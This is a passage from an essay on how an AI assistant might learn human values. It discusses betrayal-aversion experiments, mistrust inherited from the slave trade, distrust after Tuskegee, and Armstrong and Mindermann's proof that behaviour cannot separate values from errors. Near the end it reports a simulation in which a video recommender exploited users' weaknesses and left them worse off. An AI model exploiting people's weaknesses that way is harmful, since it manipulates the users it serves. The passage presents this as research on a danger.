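This is the best evidence that betrayal aversion exists, but it leaves some doubt about what exactly people dislike. In the version with the random draw, investors didn't learn of a betrayal, and their own partner's choice didn't determine their pay. They may have minded the betrayal itself or only finding out about it, and Aimone and Houser leave this question to future research. An assistant could spare someone bad news by keeping quiet, but someone who minds the betrayal itself would want the assistant to prevent it.

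### People who would rather trust than gamble

Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2011), in *Betrayal aversion versus principled trustfulness*, found close to the opposite. They gave 75 Cornell students $5 each and two decisions to make. One was whether to hand the $5 to a stranger, who would receive $20 and could return $10 or nothing. The other was whether to bet the $5 on a draw from an urn, which would also pay $10 or nothing. The researchers told each student the odds, which were the same for both decisions.

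When the odds were 80 per cent, 70 per cent of students trusted a stranger and 77.5 per cent gambled on an urn, a difference that could be chance. At 46 per cent, 54.3 per cent trusted and 28.6 per cent gambled. The worse odds reduced gambling much more than they reduced trust.

A student who trusts at 46 per cent gives up $5 for a gamble worth $4.60 on average. The betrayal cost b would have to be negative to explain this choice, as though a stranger's betrayal hurt less than bad luck. A reward function could instead include a cost for openly showing distrust, and 40 cents would be enough to explain the choice if the student is neutral about risk.

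Fetchenhauer and Dunning's own explanation is similar. They think people hate betrayal and avoid situations that expose them to it, but are even more reluctant to signal distrust to a particular person they are already dealing with. Bohnet and Zeckhauser's players named the terms on which they would trust somebody, while the Cornell students had to say yes or no to one stranger, whose code number was on the form. In a related experiment, more than 60 per cent of players handed over the money when they already had a partner, but only about 35 per cent did when that was the only way to get one.

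The studies also differed in what the partner received after a refusal. Bohnet and Zeckhauser's game gave the partner $10, while the Cornell game gave nothing, so some Cornell students may have trusted out of generosity. But Fetchenhauer and Dunning cite another experiment in which 57 per cent of people trusted a stranger and 25 per cent bet on a coin flip. When the flip also paid another participant the same amounts as in the trust game, only 28 per cent bet.

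If this account is right, an assistant would learn different values from Tomas depending on how it asked. If it asked "What odds would you need?", he would express his suspicion, but if it asked "Will you lend to this man?", he might say yes. Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer, in *Trust versus Rationality*, argue that a social norm explains much of the trust in such games and that self-interest alone can't explain it. If Tomas agrees with the norm, his yes reflects something he values. If he says yes only because refusing is embarrassing, he might be grateful for an assistant that refused for him.

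### Replications since 2020

Most recent evidence counts against betrayal aversion as a general trait. Fetchenhauer, Lang and colleagues (2020) ran two laboratory studies with 841 participants in total, reported in *Does betrayal aversion really guide trust decisions towards strangers?* They made sure that participants thought the odds were the same in the trust game and the lottery, and found no sign of betrayal aversion in either study. Participants were again more willing to trust than to gamble.

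Polipciuc ran nearly the same experiment twice on students whom their university had randomly assigned to social groups. A month after the groups formed, she found betrayal aversion, equally strong towards members of a student's own group and outsiders. Seven months later, she no longer found it. Her method, adapted from Aimone and Houser's, holds beliefs constant between the games, so the result doesn't depend on the disputed threshold rules. She notes that most earlier studies that equalise the odds and tell participants so don't find that betrayal aversion matters much. She also reports an early result from *Decomposing Trust*, in which Engelmann, Friedrichsen and colleagues removed possible motives from the trust game in a series of control experiments. Betrayal aversion seemed to play a separate role only among people who thought others were extremely trustworthy, more trustworthy than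 people in experiments usually are.

The newest study, *Betrayal is worse than loss during cooperation* (Tang, Tan and colleagues, 2026), supports the other side. About 50 participants decided whether to risk small sums that would either double or shrink by half. They saw the odds each time, and took the risk less often when a partner's choice supposedly determined the outcome than when chance did. In a model with separate terms for betrayal aversion and loss aversion, betrayal aversion reduced cooperation more.

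The reviews published with *Betrayal is worse than loss during cooperation* raise serious doubts about that comparison. The partners' choices were randomly generated, and six participants said they had doubted that the partners were real. The betrayal term may also include a dislike of unequal outcomes. One reviewer pointed out that the term appears to be zero for about half the participants. The researchers have agreed to make more cautious claims. If the zeros are real, betrayal aversion resembles positional concern in Costa Rica, where an average would have misdescribed most of the students.

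### Is betrayal aversion worth serving?

Betrayal aversion seems to reflect a real harm to the person who has it. Participants in Tang and colleagues' study rated their happiness at about 3.1 when they lost money because of a partner and 3.8 when they lost it by chance. But they were also happier when a partner repaid their trust than when they won by luck, at 8.3 against 7.8. An assistant that kept Tomas away from strangers would spare him the hurt but also deprive him of that pleasure.

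In the original game, the two mistakes cost about the same. Suppose 40 per cent of partners are honest, so that trusting is worth $10.80 on average. If betrayal costs a user an extra $3 and the assistant ignores this, the user takes the risk. The expected cost of betrayal is $1.80, which leaves the user $1 worse off than with the safe option. If the user doesn't mind betrayal and the assistant assumes a cost of $3, it declines and the user misses out on an average of 80 cents. Because the two losses are so close and people vary so much, a default in either direction is hard to justify. It makes more sense to measure b for each user, with both kinds of question.

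However, one person's betrayal aversion also affects how others behave. In the version of Aimone and Houser's game with random payment, the partners didn't know that investors would never learn who had betrayed them. When the researchers told everyone this, the share of partners who kept the $28 rose from 66.3 to 85.3 per cent. The average return on trusting fell from $6.38 to $3.91, less than the safe $5, and the share of investors who trusted dropped from 92 to 58.8 per cent. Aimone and Houser infer that some partners behave honestly because they don't want to make anyone feel betrayed, and stop once they know that nobody will.

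The change could have other causes. Each partner now also knew that their choice would go into a pool and might determine a different investor's pay, which may have made them feel less responsible. The researchers also put both groups in one room instead of the two they had used before. But if Aimone and Houser are right, an assistant that persuaded its users not to mind betrayal could make strangers less honest towards everyone, including people who had never used it.

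An assistant could spread Tomas's 1,000 over a hundred small borrowers and tell him only the total. If borrowers stayed as honest as they are now, he would get back about 1,350 without ever learning who had cheated him. But fewer of them might repay if they knew that no lender would find out. *Harnessing the Benefits of Betrayal Aversion* suggests giving people the option of not knowing, as a compromise. The assistant could record what each borrower did and let Tomas decide whether to look.

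## Mistrust handed down from the slave trade, and zero-sum thinking in the United States

If Tomas got his low opinion of strangers from his grandparents, it may fit their town better than his. Two large studies trace attitudes like his back through several generations. *The Slave Trade and the Origins of Mistrust in Africa* (Nunn and Wantchekon, 2011) links mistrust in present-day Africa to the transatlantic and Indian Ocean slave trades.

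Early in those trades, most captives came from wars and large raids. Later, people found that they could get guns and iron weapons by selling others, so neighbours and relatives became dangerous too. In the 1840s a missionary, Sigismund Koelle, asked 144 former slaves in Sierra Leone how they had lost their freedom. Just over 40 per cent said they had been kidnapped, just under 25 per cent said they had been captured in war, and almost 20 per cent said a relative or friend had sold them. One man had boarded a Portuguese ship at the invitation of "a treacherous friend". Most of the rest had been enslaved through the courts, where an accusation of witchcraft could be enough. Nunn and Wantchekon hypothesise that in these conditions a rule of thumb of trusting nobody served people better than trust did, so it spread, and parents taught it to their children.

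### From slave ships to survey answers

The trust data come from the 2005 Afrobarometer survey, in which some 20,000 adults in 17 countries rated their trust in relatives, neighbours, the local council, their own ethnic group and other ethnic groups on a scale from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("a lot"). To measure the raids, Nunn and Wantchekon estimated how many people traders had shipped from each ethnic group between 1400 and 1900, using records of about 100,000 slaves whose ethnic identity is known. They divided each estimate by the area of the group's land and took a logarithm so that a few very large numbers wouldn't dominate.

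People from heavily raided groups reported less trust on all five questions, even compared with people in the same country of similar age, education, occupation and religion. An increase of one standard deviation in the raiding measure goes with a drop of about 0.15 points in trust in neighbours. The difference between groups is noticeable, but by the paper's breakdown the raids account for only about 1 per cent of the variation in trust in neighbours, so an assistant could infer very little about a user's suspicion from their ethnicity.

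The raided groups may already have been less trusting, which made them easier to divide and capture. To test this, Nunn and Wantchekon used distance from the coast as an instrument, meaning something that changed how many people the traders took but could not affect trust today in any other way. Traders bought slaves at the coast, so groups further inland lost fewer people. Most of the regions studied had no overseas trade before the slave trades, so being near the coast hadn't already made some groups richer. When the researchers used only the differences in raiding that distance predicts, the effect on trust in neighbours was slightly larger than before (−0.245 against −0.202).

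The instrument fails if living near the sea affects trust for reasons other than the slave trade. Nunn and Wantchekon checked ten Asian countries and a second sample from Chile, Norway, Sweden and the United Kingdom, and found no link between trust and distance from the coast. They also controlled for colonial railways, missions, reliance on fishing and distance from the old Saharan trade routes. An unmeasured influence could still affect the result, but it would have to operate along African coasts and not elsewhere.

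### What people take with them when they move

The raids could have lowered trust by changing what parents taught their children, or by damaging courts and governments so badly that people still cheat more today. In the first case the mistrust is inherited, and in the second it may be an accurate response to present surroundings. Nunn and Wantchekon could separate the two because about 45 per cent of the respondents lived outside their ancestors' homeland. People who move keep their upbringing but leave the local courts, officials and neighbours behind. Each respondent got one score for the raids on their ancestors and another for the raids on the place where they now live. The two scores are the same for anyone still living in the homeland, so the comparison depends entirely on the people who moved.

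| Trust in | Effect of raids on one's ancestors | Effect of raids on one's present location | Ancestors' share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relatives | −0.155 | −0.045 | 78% |
| Neighbours | −0.182 | −0.045 | 80% |
| Local council | −0.100 | −0.045 | 69% |
| Own ethnic group | −0.169 | −0.043 | 80% |
| Other ethnic groups | −0.090 | −0.047 | 66% |

The last column divides the first effect by the sum of the two. Nunn and Wantchekon's own estimates of the inherited share vary with the test. They attribute 85 to 100 per cent of the effect on trust in other people to inherited norms, but only a little over half of the effect on trust in the council. Members of raided groups also rated their councillors as more corrupt and less willing to listen, and allowing for those ratings cut the effect on trust in the council almost in half. Overall, they conclude that inheritance accounts for at least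 half of the effect.

"Inherited" here covers norms, beliefs and values alike, which is a problem for value learning. A mover may have inherited a low estimate of other people's honesty or a strong aversion to betrayal, and the survey doesn't distinguish between them. The test is also weak for trust in relatives. A mover's relatives descend from the same raided group, so if the raids made that group less honest, distrusting them could be accurate wherever the mover lives. This is less of a problem for trust in other ethnic groups, because Nunn and Wantchekon also controlled for how heavily raiders had hit the other groups in the respondent's town, and the effect of the respondent's own ancestry hardly changed. They couldn't rule out that traders had captured more of the trusting people and left the suspicious ones to raise the next generation.

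### One group's gain as another's loss

Chinoy, Nunn and colleagues (2026) studied zero-sum thinking, the belief that one person's or group's gain tends to be another's loss, in *Zero-Sum Thinking and the Roots of US Political Differences*. This belief often gives people a reason for distrust, because if a stranger can gain only when you lose, his wanting to deal with you is a bad sign. The belief is true of Mara's rank among her colleagues but not of their pay, since they could all get a raise.

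The researchers surveyed about 20,400 US residents between 2020 and 2023. Respondents rated their agreement with four statements that one group gains at another's expense. The statements covered ethnic groups, citizens and non-citizens, trading countries, and income classes. People who agreed with one statement tended to agree with the others, so the researchers combined the answers into an index from 0 to 1. The average was just over 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.21. Respondents also described where their parents and grandparents grew up and how well off those households were. Because great-grandparents ran the home where a grandfather grew up, these answers also give some information about them, extending the history to four generations.

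People whose families had risen in relative income tended to hold less zero-sum views. Each step that respondents had moved up from their parents' household on a five-step income scale was associated with a zero-sum index about 0.022 lower, and the association was nearly as strong for steps climbed by earlier generations. Moving down the scale made no clear difference, which doesn't fit a simple account in which people learn from hardship that one person's gain is another's loss.

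Immigrants scored 0.044 lower on zero-sum thinking than people without a recent family history of immigration. Immigrants' children scored 0.029 to 0.032 lower, but their grandchildren scored no differently. The link with slavery has lasted longer. Black respondents scored 0.048 higher than white respondents, and among Black respondents, those who reported an enslaved ancestor scored another 0.020 higher. People who grew up in a county where slaves made up half the population in 1860 scored about 0.02 higher than people from a county that had none.

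These are associations, because the American study has no measure like distance from the coast to help separate cause from coincidence. Family histories also depend on what people know and choose to report. When asked about enslaved ancestors, 44 per cent of Black respondents didn't know. The few white respondents who reported an enslaved ancestor, often counting indentured servitude or wartime imprisonment, scored 0.144 higher than other white respondents. Chinoy and colleagues think the gap among Black respondents is smaller because slavery and the racism that followed harmed all Black Americans, whether or not their own ancestors were enslaved. People who already see the world as a struggle may also be more inclined to report that their ancestors were enslaved.

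The paper warns that zero-sum thinking can outlast the conditions that made it true, which it calls cultural mismatch. But some of this thinking seems to respond to fairly recent conditions. The incomes of the poorer half of Americans grew by 12 to 88 per cent a decade before 1970, and by −5 to 14 per cent a decade since. Younger Americans, who grew up in the slower decades, think in more zero-sum terms. Across many countries, so do people who experienced slower growth in their first 20 years, after allowing for age. A 25-year-old who thinks other people's gains are her losses may be describing her home town fairly well, even if she is wrong about international trade.

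### Does a terrible origin discredit an attitude?

Anyone who discounts mistrust because it goes back to slave raids should also discount the trust of people whose ancestors lived far inland, since they inherited it in the same way. Neither group checked its belief against the evidence. Showing that either belief is mistaken requires comparing it with how people behave now. Afrobarometer surveys recorded whether respondents trusted their neighbours, but had no measure of whether the neighbours were honest.

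If a man's trust depends more on where his ancestors lived than on where he lives, his belief responds only weakly to the people around him and could easily be out of date. An assistant should therefore look up the facts for him, but the history doesn't justify overruling him. It gives even less reason to dismiss a dislike of betrayal, because everyone's likes and dislikes have origins, and a dislike isn't a claim about the world that can go out of date as a belief can.

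The raids also changed what people stood to lose. Suppose that accepting a neighbour's invitation brings a gain of 1 if the neighbour is honest and a loss of 1,000 if he sells the guest into slavery. Accepting makes sense only if the probability that he is honest is above 1,000/1,001, or about 99.9 per cent, so a person could refuse while thinking very well of the neighbours. If the worst that a dishonest neighbour can do today is a loss of 2, the required probability falls to two in three. A descendant who still wants near certainty may be right about other people's honesty but wrong about the stakes. In that case, an assistant that gave him statistics on honesty would not correct his mistake.

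### How distrust hides the evidence against it

Tomas finds out when a stranger he trusted cheats him, but he doesn't find out whether a stranger he turned away would have paid. Experience therefore corrects only his misplaced trust, so he will end up too pessimistic on average even if he starts out with no bias.

Fetchenhauer and Dunning tested this explanation in *Why So Cynical?* (2010). According to PsyBlog's *The Trust Gap*, 120 participants watched 56 short videos of other people and decided whether to entrust each of them with €7.50. The money would grow to €30, which the other person could share or keep. Participants expected 52 per cent to share, but 80 per cent did. Participants were still pessimistic when they were paid for accurate estimates. Some participants learned each person's decision whether or not they had trusted that person. Their estimate rose to 71 per cent, and they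 handed over the money 70 per cent of the time. Participants who learned only the decisions of people they had trusted remained more cynical.

The same gap appears in two earlier studies that Dunning and colleagues describe. Participants expected 45 per cent of partners to return money in one study and 59 per cent in the other, while the true figures were 79 and 90 per cent. Psychologie Aktuell's *If only we knew how trustworthy we are* mentions that people may also underestimate others to avoid costly mistakes. That may well happen, but a person who fears such a mistake can demand better odds without misjudging the actual odds.

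These experiments support treating distrust as an error where most people are honest, but complete feedback would confirm a person's suspicions in a place where most people cheat. Either way, an assistant could find out for Tomas whether the borrowers he turned down later repaid other lenders, which he never learns now, and he wouldn't have to risk 1,000. The sample would be imperfect, because other lenders probably accept the more reliable borrowers, but it would be better than relying on his experience with the one borrower who swindled him.

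Cynical people may also get worse treatment than others. Stavrova, Ehlebracht and Vohs (2020) cite studies in which cynical people have more conflict at work, more trouble in their marriages and less support from others. Bad treatment could have made them cynical, or their cynicism could provoke it. If their cynicism provokes it, their experience is misleading evidence about how people treat everyone else.

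### When everyone distrusts

In some places distrust is accurate and stays accurate because everybody distrusts. Suppose Tomas and a stranger agree to swap goods by post. Each must send either real goods or worthless ones before seeing what the other has sent. Each person's goods are worth 5 to their owner and 10 to the other person. (The amounts are adapted from a game that Dunning and colleagues used.) Someone who cheats an honest partner keeps their own goods and gets the partner's, which are worth 15 together, but loses 8 to a mixture of fines, gossip and guilt, which leaves 7. In the table, Tomas's payoff comes first.

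| | Stranger sends real goods | Stranger sends worthless goods |
|---|---|---|
| Tomas sends real goods | 10, 10 | 0, 7 |
| Tomas sends worthless goods | 7, 0 | 5, 5 |

If Tomas expects honesty, he does best by being honest, since 10 beats 7. If he expects to be cheated, he does best by cheating, since 5 beats 0. The stranger faces the same choice. When a share p of the town is honest, sending real goods pays better if

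10p > 7p + 5(1 − p)

which means that p must exceed 5/8, or 62.5 per cent. In a town where 60 per cent are honest, anyone who knows this figure will do better by cheating. As people switch, the figure falls, until everyone cheats and everyone gets 5. In a town that starts at 65 per cent, the same reasoning leads everyone to honesty and a payoff of 10. Nobody in the first town is especially greedy. They would all prefer an honest swap, and their distrust is correct at every stage.

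The penalty for cheating matters too. If the courts decay and the penalty drops from 8 to 3, cheating an honest partner yields 12, which makes cheating the better choice even in a town where everyone else is honest. Nunn and Wantchekon borrow a model from the economist Guido Tabellini in which people with weak norms of cooperation vote for weaker enforcement, weaker enforcement leads to more cheating, and the next generation learns to expect it. They suggest that a loop of this kind is one reason mistrust has lasted. It can't be the whole explanation, because people in their data who had moved away kept much of their mistrust.

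An assistant that convinced Tomas his distrust was a mistake would leave him 5 worse off on every swap in the first town. But if it advised most people there, it could try to get more than 62.5 per cent of them to switch together, and tell each of them that the others were switching. Distrust makes such a town worse off even though no individual is making a mistake, and a learner that models each person separately cannot represent this.

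### Distrust among people who have been wronged

From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service followed about 400 Black men with syphilis in and around Tuskegee, Alabama. Its doctors led the men to think they were being treated and withheld penicillin even after it became the standard cure. A Black patient who knows this history might avoid clinics and refuse to join a drug trial. An assistant that helps her with her health has to decide whether to treat her distrust as one of her values or as an error.

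Several philosophers have argued that distrust like hers can be justified and valuable. Meena Krishnamurthy, drawing on Martin Luther King Jr., defines distrust as a confident belief that others will not act justly. According to Matthes's *On the Democratic Value of Distrust* (2015), Krishnamurthy argues that distrust moved King and his supporters to act against injustice, and that it can protect a minority from tyranny, as constitutional checks and balances do. *Distrust, Privilege, and the Quest for Invulnerability* (Blog of the APA, 2023) defends distrust "from the bottom" as a justified response to a history of subjugation, but criticises the distrust with which privileged people protect their position.

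Katherine Hawley's account is more precise about what the patient distrusts. On her view, to distrust someone to do something is to believe that they have a commitment to do it, yet not rely on them to keep it. In D'Cruz's example in *Trust and Distrust*, it makes no sense to distrust your colleagues to bring champagne unless they have a commitment to bring it. (By this standard, the people in the videos who kept the €30 may have betrayed nobody, since the rules allowed them to keep it.) Doctors do have a commitment to tell patients the truth, and the doctors at Tuskegee broke it for 40 years. But a commitment isn't enough to justify distrust. A racist patient who distrusts a Black surgeon is right that the surgeon has a commitment to treat him well, but his distrust is unjustified because he has no good reason to expect the surgeon to break it.

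Matthes goes further than Krishnamurthy and argues that a healthy distrust of those in power is part of democracy itself, whether or not it prevents abuses. If something similar is true of medicine, the patient's attitude may be partly a value. She may think nobody should have to take a doctor's word on faith, and she could still think so after seeing excellent statistics about her local hospital.

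The case against her distrust rests mostly on the harm it does. *Skepticism* points out that under oppression distrust may be both necessary and harmful to the person who holds it. A patient who stays away from clinics goes without treatment and never finds out which visits would have gone well. D'Cruz has argued elsewhere that distrust distorts how people interpret what others do, and that it insults and excludes people who have done nothing wrong. For example, the patient also avoids a young doctor who had no part in Tuskegee. He recommends being sceptical of one's own feelings of trust and distrust, and curious about who might turn out to deserve trust.

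As D'Cruz notes, someone can withhold trust without distrusting, and wait and see. An assistant could help the patient do that by starting with a blood pressure check, where little can go wrong, and by getting written answers about a trial's risks and funding before she decides whether to join. It should also record what she distrusts doctors to do, since she might rely on a nurse for a flu vaccine but not on a researcher to mention side effects. A system that stored a single number for her trust in medicine would either press her to join the trial or stop reminding her about the vaccine.

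## A proof that behaviour alone cannot separate values from errors

Researchers who study status and distrust watch people choose, but they also ask questions, announce the odds, or keep investors from learning who betrayed them. A system that has only a record of choices cannot make up for the lack of these methods with a longer record. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that even a complete record would not be enough to separate values from errors.

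Their model divides a person into a reward function R, which gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1, and a planner p, which contains all the person's skill and bias. The planner turns a reward function into a policy, a rule for what the person does in every situation. An observer sees only the policy, π. A pair (p, R) is compatible with π if p(R) = π, which means that someone with those wants and that way of planning would behave exactly as this person does.

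In the model, the observer already knows Mara's whole policy, which makes its task as easy as possible. It can predict what she would do with any two job offers, including offers she will never get, so more data would add nothing. It still has to work out which compatible pair is right.

### Any reward function fits any behaviour

The first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function, some planner produces π from that reward function. A planner that ignores the reward function and always produces π proves this. Such a planner would produce Mara's behaviour whatever she wanted, so her behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function.

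Other ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning are milder. Doubling every reward is harmless because it leaves the best choice unchanged, and some ambiguities disappear once the observer has seen a rational person act in enough different environments. The ambiguity between values and errors remains, because a person can plan badly in every environment.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the possible damage as regret, the difference between the most reward an AI could have obtained under the person's true reward function and the reward it did obtain. They use a bound from Everitt and colleagues' work on corrupted rewards, which says that whatever the AI does, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret possible.

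This is because any reward function R has an opposite, −R. Suppose the AI earns a total reward of V under R, where the best possible total is B and the worst is W. Its regret is B − V if R is true and V − W if −R is true. These add up to B − W, so at least one of them is half of that or more. For example, suppose one job is worth 1 to Mara and the other −1, and her assistant doesn't know which is which. Choosing the wrong job gives a regret of 2. Tossing a coin gives an average regret of 1 whichever job is better, and no other method guarantees a smaller average.

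### Why preferring simple explanations does not help

The result so far is unsurprising, because the observer has assumed nothing about how people plan. Similarly, infinitely many curves pass through the points on any graph, and scientists choose among them by preferring simple ones. The paper's main result is that this preference, known as Occam's razor, doesn't solve the problem. Complexity here means the length of the shortest computer program that produces something.

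Armstrong and Mindermann construct three degenerate pairs, which fit any policy perfectly but are absurd as accounts of a person:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner produces π regardless.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do. The reward is 1 for the action that π specifies and 0 for any other, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The person wants to avoid exactly what they do. The reward is −1 for the action that π specifies and 0 for any other, and the planner picks the lowest.

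All three degenerate pairs are nearly as simple as any compatible pair can be. Adding a short instruction to run the planner on the reward function turns a program that describes a compatible pair into one that describes the policy, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. Each degenerate pair consists of the policy plus a few short instructions, so it can't be much more complex than the policy. If Mara's policy took a million bits to describe and the extra instructions took a hundred, every compatible pair would need at least 999,900 bits and the degenerate ones at most 1,000,100.

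A similar argument applies if we reverse both the planner and the reward in the true pair (p, R). Let −p be the planner that, given any reward function, does what p would do given its opposite. Then −p does the same thing given −R as p does given R, because the two minus signs cancel. The reversed pair takes hardly any more code to describe than the true one, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish what a person wants from the opposite.

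The proofs of both results assume a "reasonable" programming language, meaning one in which these operations are short. Some such condition is necessary, since anyone could invent a language in which the true account of Mara is the single character 0. The proofs also allow a small difference in complexity between the pairs. When complexity is converted into probability in the usual way, each additional bit halves an explanation's probability, so even a ten-bit difference would make one pair about a thousand times as probable as the other. But that advantage would come from the choice of language, and a language with a shorter command for "minimise" than for "maximise" could favour the reversed pair.

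The claim that a sensible account of a person is more complex than the degenerate accounts is only a conjecture. A sensible account is one that agrees with human judgements about when people are irrational. One argument for the conjecture concerns anchoring, the tendency of irrelevant numbers to influence people's estimates. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seems to have been stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible account would have to include the size of the bias for each product and each person, which the degenerate accounts leave out. A second argument is that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple theory of human rationality without finding one.

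If the conjecture is true, a learner that prefers simple explanations will favour absurd ones. Even if it is false, simplicity won't reliably separate the sensible account from its reverse. Changing the measure of complexity doesn't seem to help. If the measure counts a program's running time as well as its length, the degenerate pairs are still among the simplest, given some technical conditions. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be equally complex would exclude the three pairs above, but other absurd pairs could split their complexity equally, or in any other required proportion.

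### Six accounts of Mara

Suppose Mara chooses between jobs as if being ahead of her colleagues added 30,000 a year to her salary. Each account below predicts the same choices for every possible pair of offers.

| What Mara wants | How she plans | What an assistant would do for her |
|---|---|---|
| Pay, and to be ahead | Picks the best offer | Recommend the job paying 70,000 among lower-paid colleagues |
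| Pay only | Mistakenly adds 30,000 to any offer that puts her ahead | Recommend the job paying 80,000, and play down what others earn |
| Low pay, and to be behind | Picks the offer she likes least | Find her a badly paid job in a well-paid team |
| Nothing | Acts as she does regardless | Nothing in particular |
| To make the choices she makes | Does what she wants at each moment | Help her do whatever she would have done anyway |
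| To avoid the choices she makes | Does what she least wants at each moment | Stop her from doing whatever she is about to do |

Nobody would believe the last four accounts, but economists seriously disagree about the first two. In the Harvard survey, people often gave up income for rank but seldom gave up vacation for it, which made the second account, random error, a poor explanation. That argument assumes that people are about equally careful in both kinds of choice. The assumption is reasonable, but the answers don't support it, because a planner that makes mistakes about salaries and not about vacations would fit them just as well.

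### Assumptions that observation cannot supply

People often agree when they judge one another's wants and mistakes. Since the theorem applies to human observers too, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation. They call these normative assumptions, meaning beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. The Boltzmann formula is one, because it specifies that errors are random. They compare the problem to David Hume's argument that descriptions of how things are cannot establish how they ought to be without a further premise.

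Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, compare normative assumptions to the labels in a training set. One of their examples is that somebody who is red in the face and shouting insults at you is probably angry, and that this is bad. Programmers may add such assumptions without noticing when they correct "obvious" errors in the data. Another example is a rule to remove a person's unconscious prejudices and fears. An assistant following that rule might discount Tomas's suspicion of strangers, but before it could apply the rule to a Black patient's wariness of medical trials, somebody would have to decide whether that wariness is an unconscious fear or a sound judgement.

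People share these assumptions only in part. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. The study attributed this to different cultural ideas of what a person is, and not to differences in what the two groups knew. People also disagree about the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles. The first choice is between $500,000 for certain and a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $2,500,000, an 89 per cent chance of $500,000 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. The second is between an 11 per cent chance of $500,000 and a 10 per cent chance of $2,500,000. Many people take the certain money in the first and the larger prize in the second. Expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk, forbids this combination. With the utility of nothing set at zero, the first choice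 implies that

u(500,000) > 0.10 × u(2,500,000) + 0.89 × u(500,000)

and subtracting the last term from both sides gives

0.11 × u(500,000) > 0.10 × u(2,500,000)

which contradicts the second choice. When Slovic and Tversky asked people which answers were rational, they got different opinions, and some people changed theirs after hearing an argument for the other side. An account of Mara's errors would therefore also reflect the culture of whoever drew it up, and perhaps which arguments that person had heard lately.

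Armstrong and Mindermann object to using evolution to decide whether concern with status is a value or an error, because this treats evolution's goals as the person's own, which they aren't. The evolutionary argument is that if concern with rank helped our ancestors survive, it may look irrational only because circumstances have changed.

A system that learns which parts of a person's behaviour are errors could also exploit them. For example, an assistant that knew Mara overrated rank could correct for that, or use it to sell her a more expensive car. Gorman and Armstrong simulated a service that recommends one video a day to each of 150 users and tries to get them to watch it to the end. When the service knew both their preferences and their weaknesses, it succeeded about 77 per cent of the time and left them worse off than if they had done something else. A version that always chose the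 video they would most enjoy succeeded only about 46 per cent of the time, but left them better off. The simulation has these effects built into its formulas, so it illustrates the danger but does not show how large it is.

### The rational agent inside

Economists face the same problem when they try to measure people's welfare from inconsistent choices. A common solution, preference purification, treats the inconsistencies as mistakes and reconstructs what people would have chosen without them. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) argues that this approach treats a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, although psychologists have found no such agent.

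One of their examples is an experiment in which students who had just received a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to give it up, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. The gap looks irrational, but it doesn't show which price is the mistake.

Another example is Joe, who takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is displayed more prominently. Suppose Joe acquires perfect information, attention, intelligence and self-control, but otherwise stays the same. He knows exactly how each option would affect his health and how much he would enjoy it. If those facts don't settle which is better, he can still take whichever is in front without making a reasoning error. Removing Joe's errors might therefore not reveal a stable preference.

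This conclusion goes further than the theorem. Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that some account of a person would match our considered judgements, and show that observation can't identify it. Infante and colleagues doubt that such an account always exists. Mara might treat rank as worth 30,000 just after seeing a list of salaries and 5,000 after a week's holiday, and neither figure has to be the true one.

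They accept that some mistakes are clear, such as paying more than necessary for identical electricity because the tariffs are confusing. They also do not object to a doctor tidying up an unconscious patient's inconsistent survey answers to reach a decision, as long as nobody claims to have discovered what the patient really wanted.

### How the economists reply

Hausman (2016), in *On the Econ within*, questions whether purification needs an inner agent. He argues that if Joe generally cares about his health and deeply regrets his sugar binges, we can infer that Joe would rather have fruit. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *‘On the Econ within’*, answer that regret depends on the setting too. Joe regrets the cake when he looks at his waistline in the mirror, but if he had arrived at the cafeteria with too little money for cake, he might have regretted having to eat fruit. An economist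 needs some standard beyond Joe's own reactions to decide which of these reflects the real Joe.

The economist Bernheim offers a stronger reply because he gives up the idea that people already have "true preferences" for us to discover. He distinguishes direct judgements, about things people want for their own sake, from indirect ones, about how to get them. In his example, Norma prefers bananas to apples and apples to pears. She turns down a red box of apples for a yellow box that she remembers as containing bananas, but the yellow box contains pears. Her indirect judgement about the boxes is wrong even though her taste in fruit is not. Bernheim would set aside choices that rest on such misunderstandings and defer to the rest, even when they conflict. If someone accepts various prices between $3 and $5 for the same object, he concludes only that it is worth between $3 and $5 to them.

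With this method, an assistant could correct Tomas's estimate of how many strangers cheat but not his dislike of betrayal. If neither of Mara's two figures for rank involved a misunderstanding, being ahead would be worth between 5,000 and 30,000 to her. Her two offers differ by 10,000, which falls within that range, so the assistant couldn't say which was better and would have to leave the choice to her. It could still advise her against giving up 40,000 to be ahead.

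Bernheim also describes a disagreement that closely resembles the theorem. Three people accept the same model, in which a person considers only options that score above a threshold on one scale and then picks the one that scores highest on another. One says the first scale measures how good an option is and the second how noticeable it is. Another says the reverse, and the third says both scales measure things the person wants. All three predict the same choices but disagree about what is good for the person.

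Sugden, in *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, accepts the example of the boxes but not a harder case from an experiment Bernheim helped run. Participants valued the same investment twice, once after seeing its final payout and once after seeing its rate of return. If the two values differed and the participant misunderstood compound interest, the researchers took the value based on the payout as correct. Sugden objects that payouts and rates are equally valid descriptions, and that people untrained in finance may not reason from either as the researchers suppose.

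The objection is weak when a person has a definite expectation. At 7 per cent a year, $100 grows to about $761 in 30 years, and anyone who forgets compounding will wrongly expect $310. But it is stronger when the person goes by feel and never works out a figure. This describes Tomas if he refuses before reading the offer.

Thoma argues in *On the possibility of an anti-paternalist behavioural welfare economics* (2021) that the framework Bernheim developed with Antonio Rangel survives Sugden's criticism once economists rethink its moral basis. Sugden describes her proposal as counting the preferences a person would reach by ideal, well-informed reasoning from their present interests. He replies that people's sense of what matters to them can shift with the situation as easily as their choice of snack.

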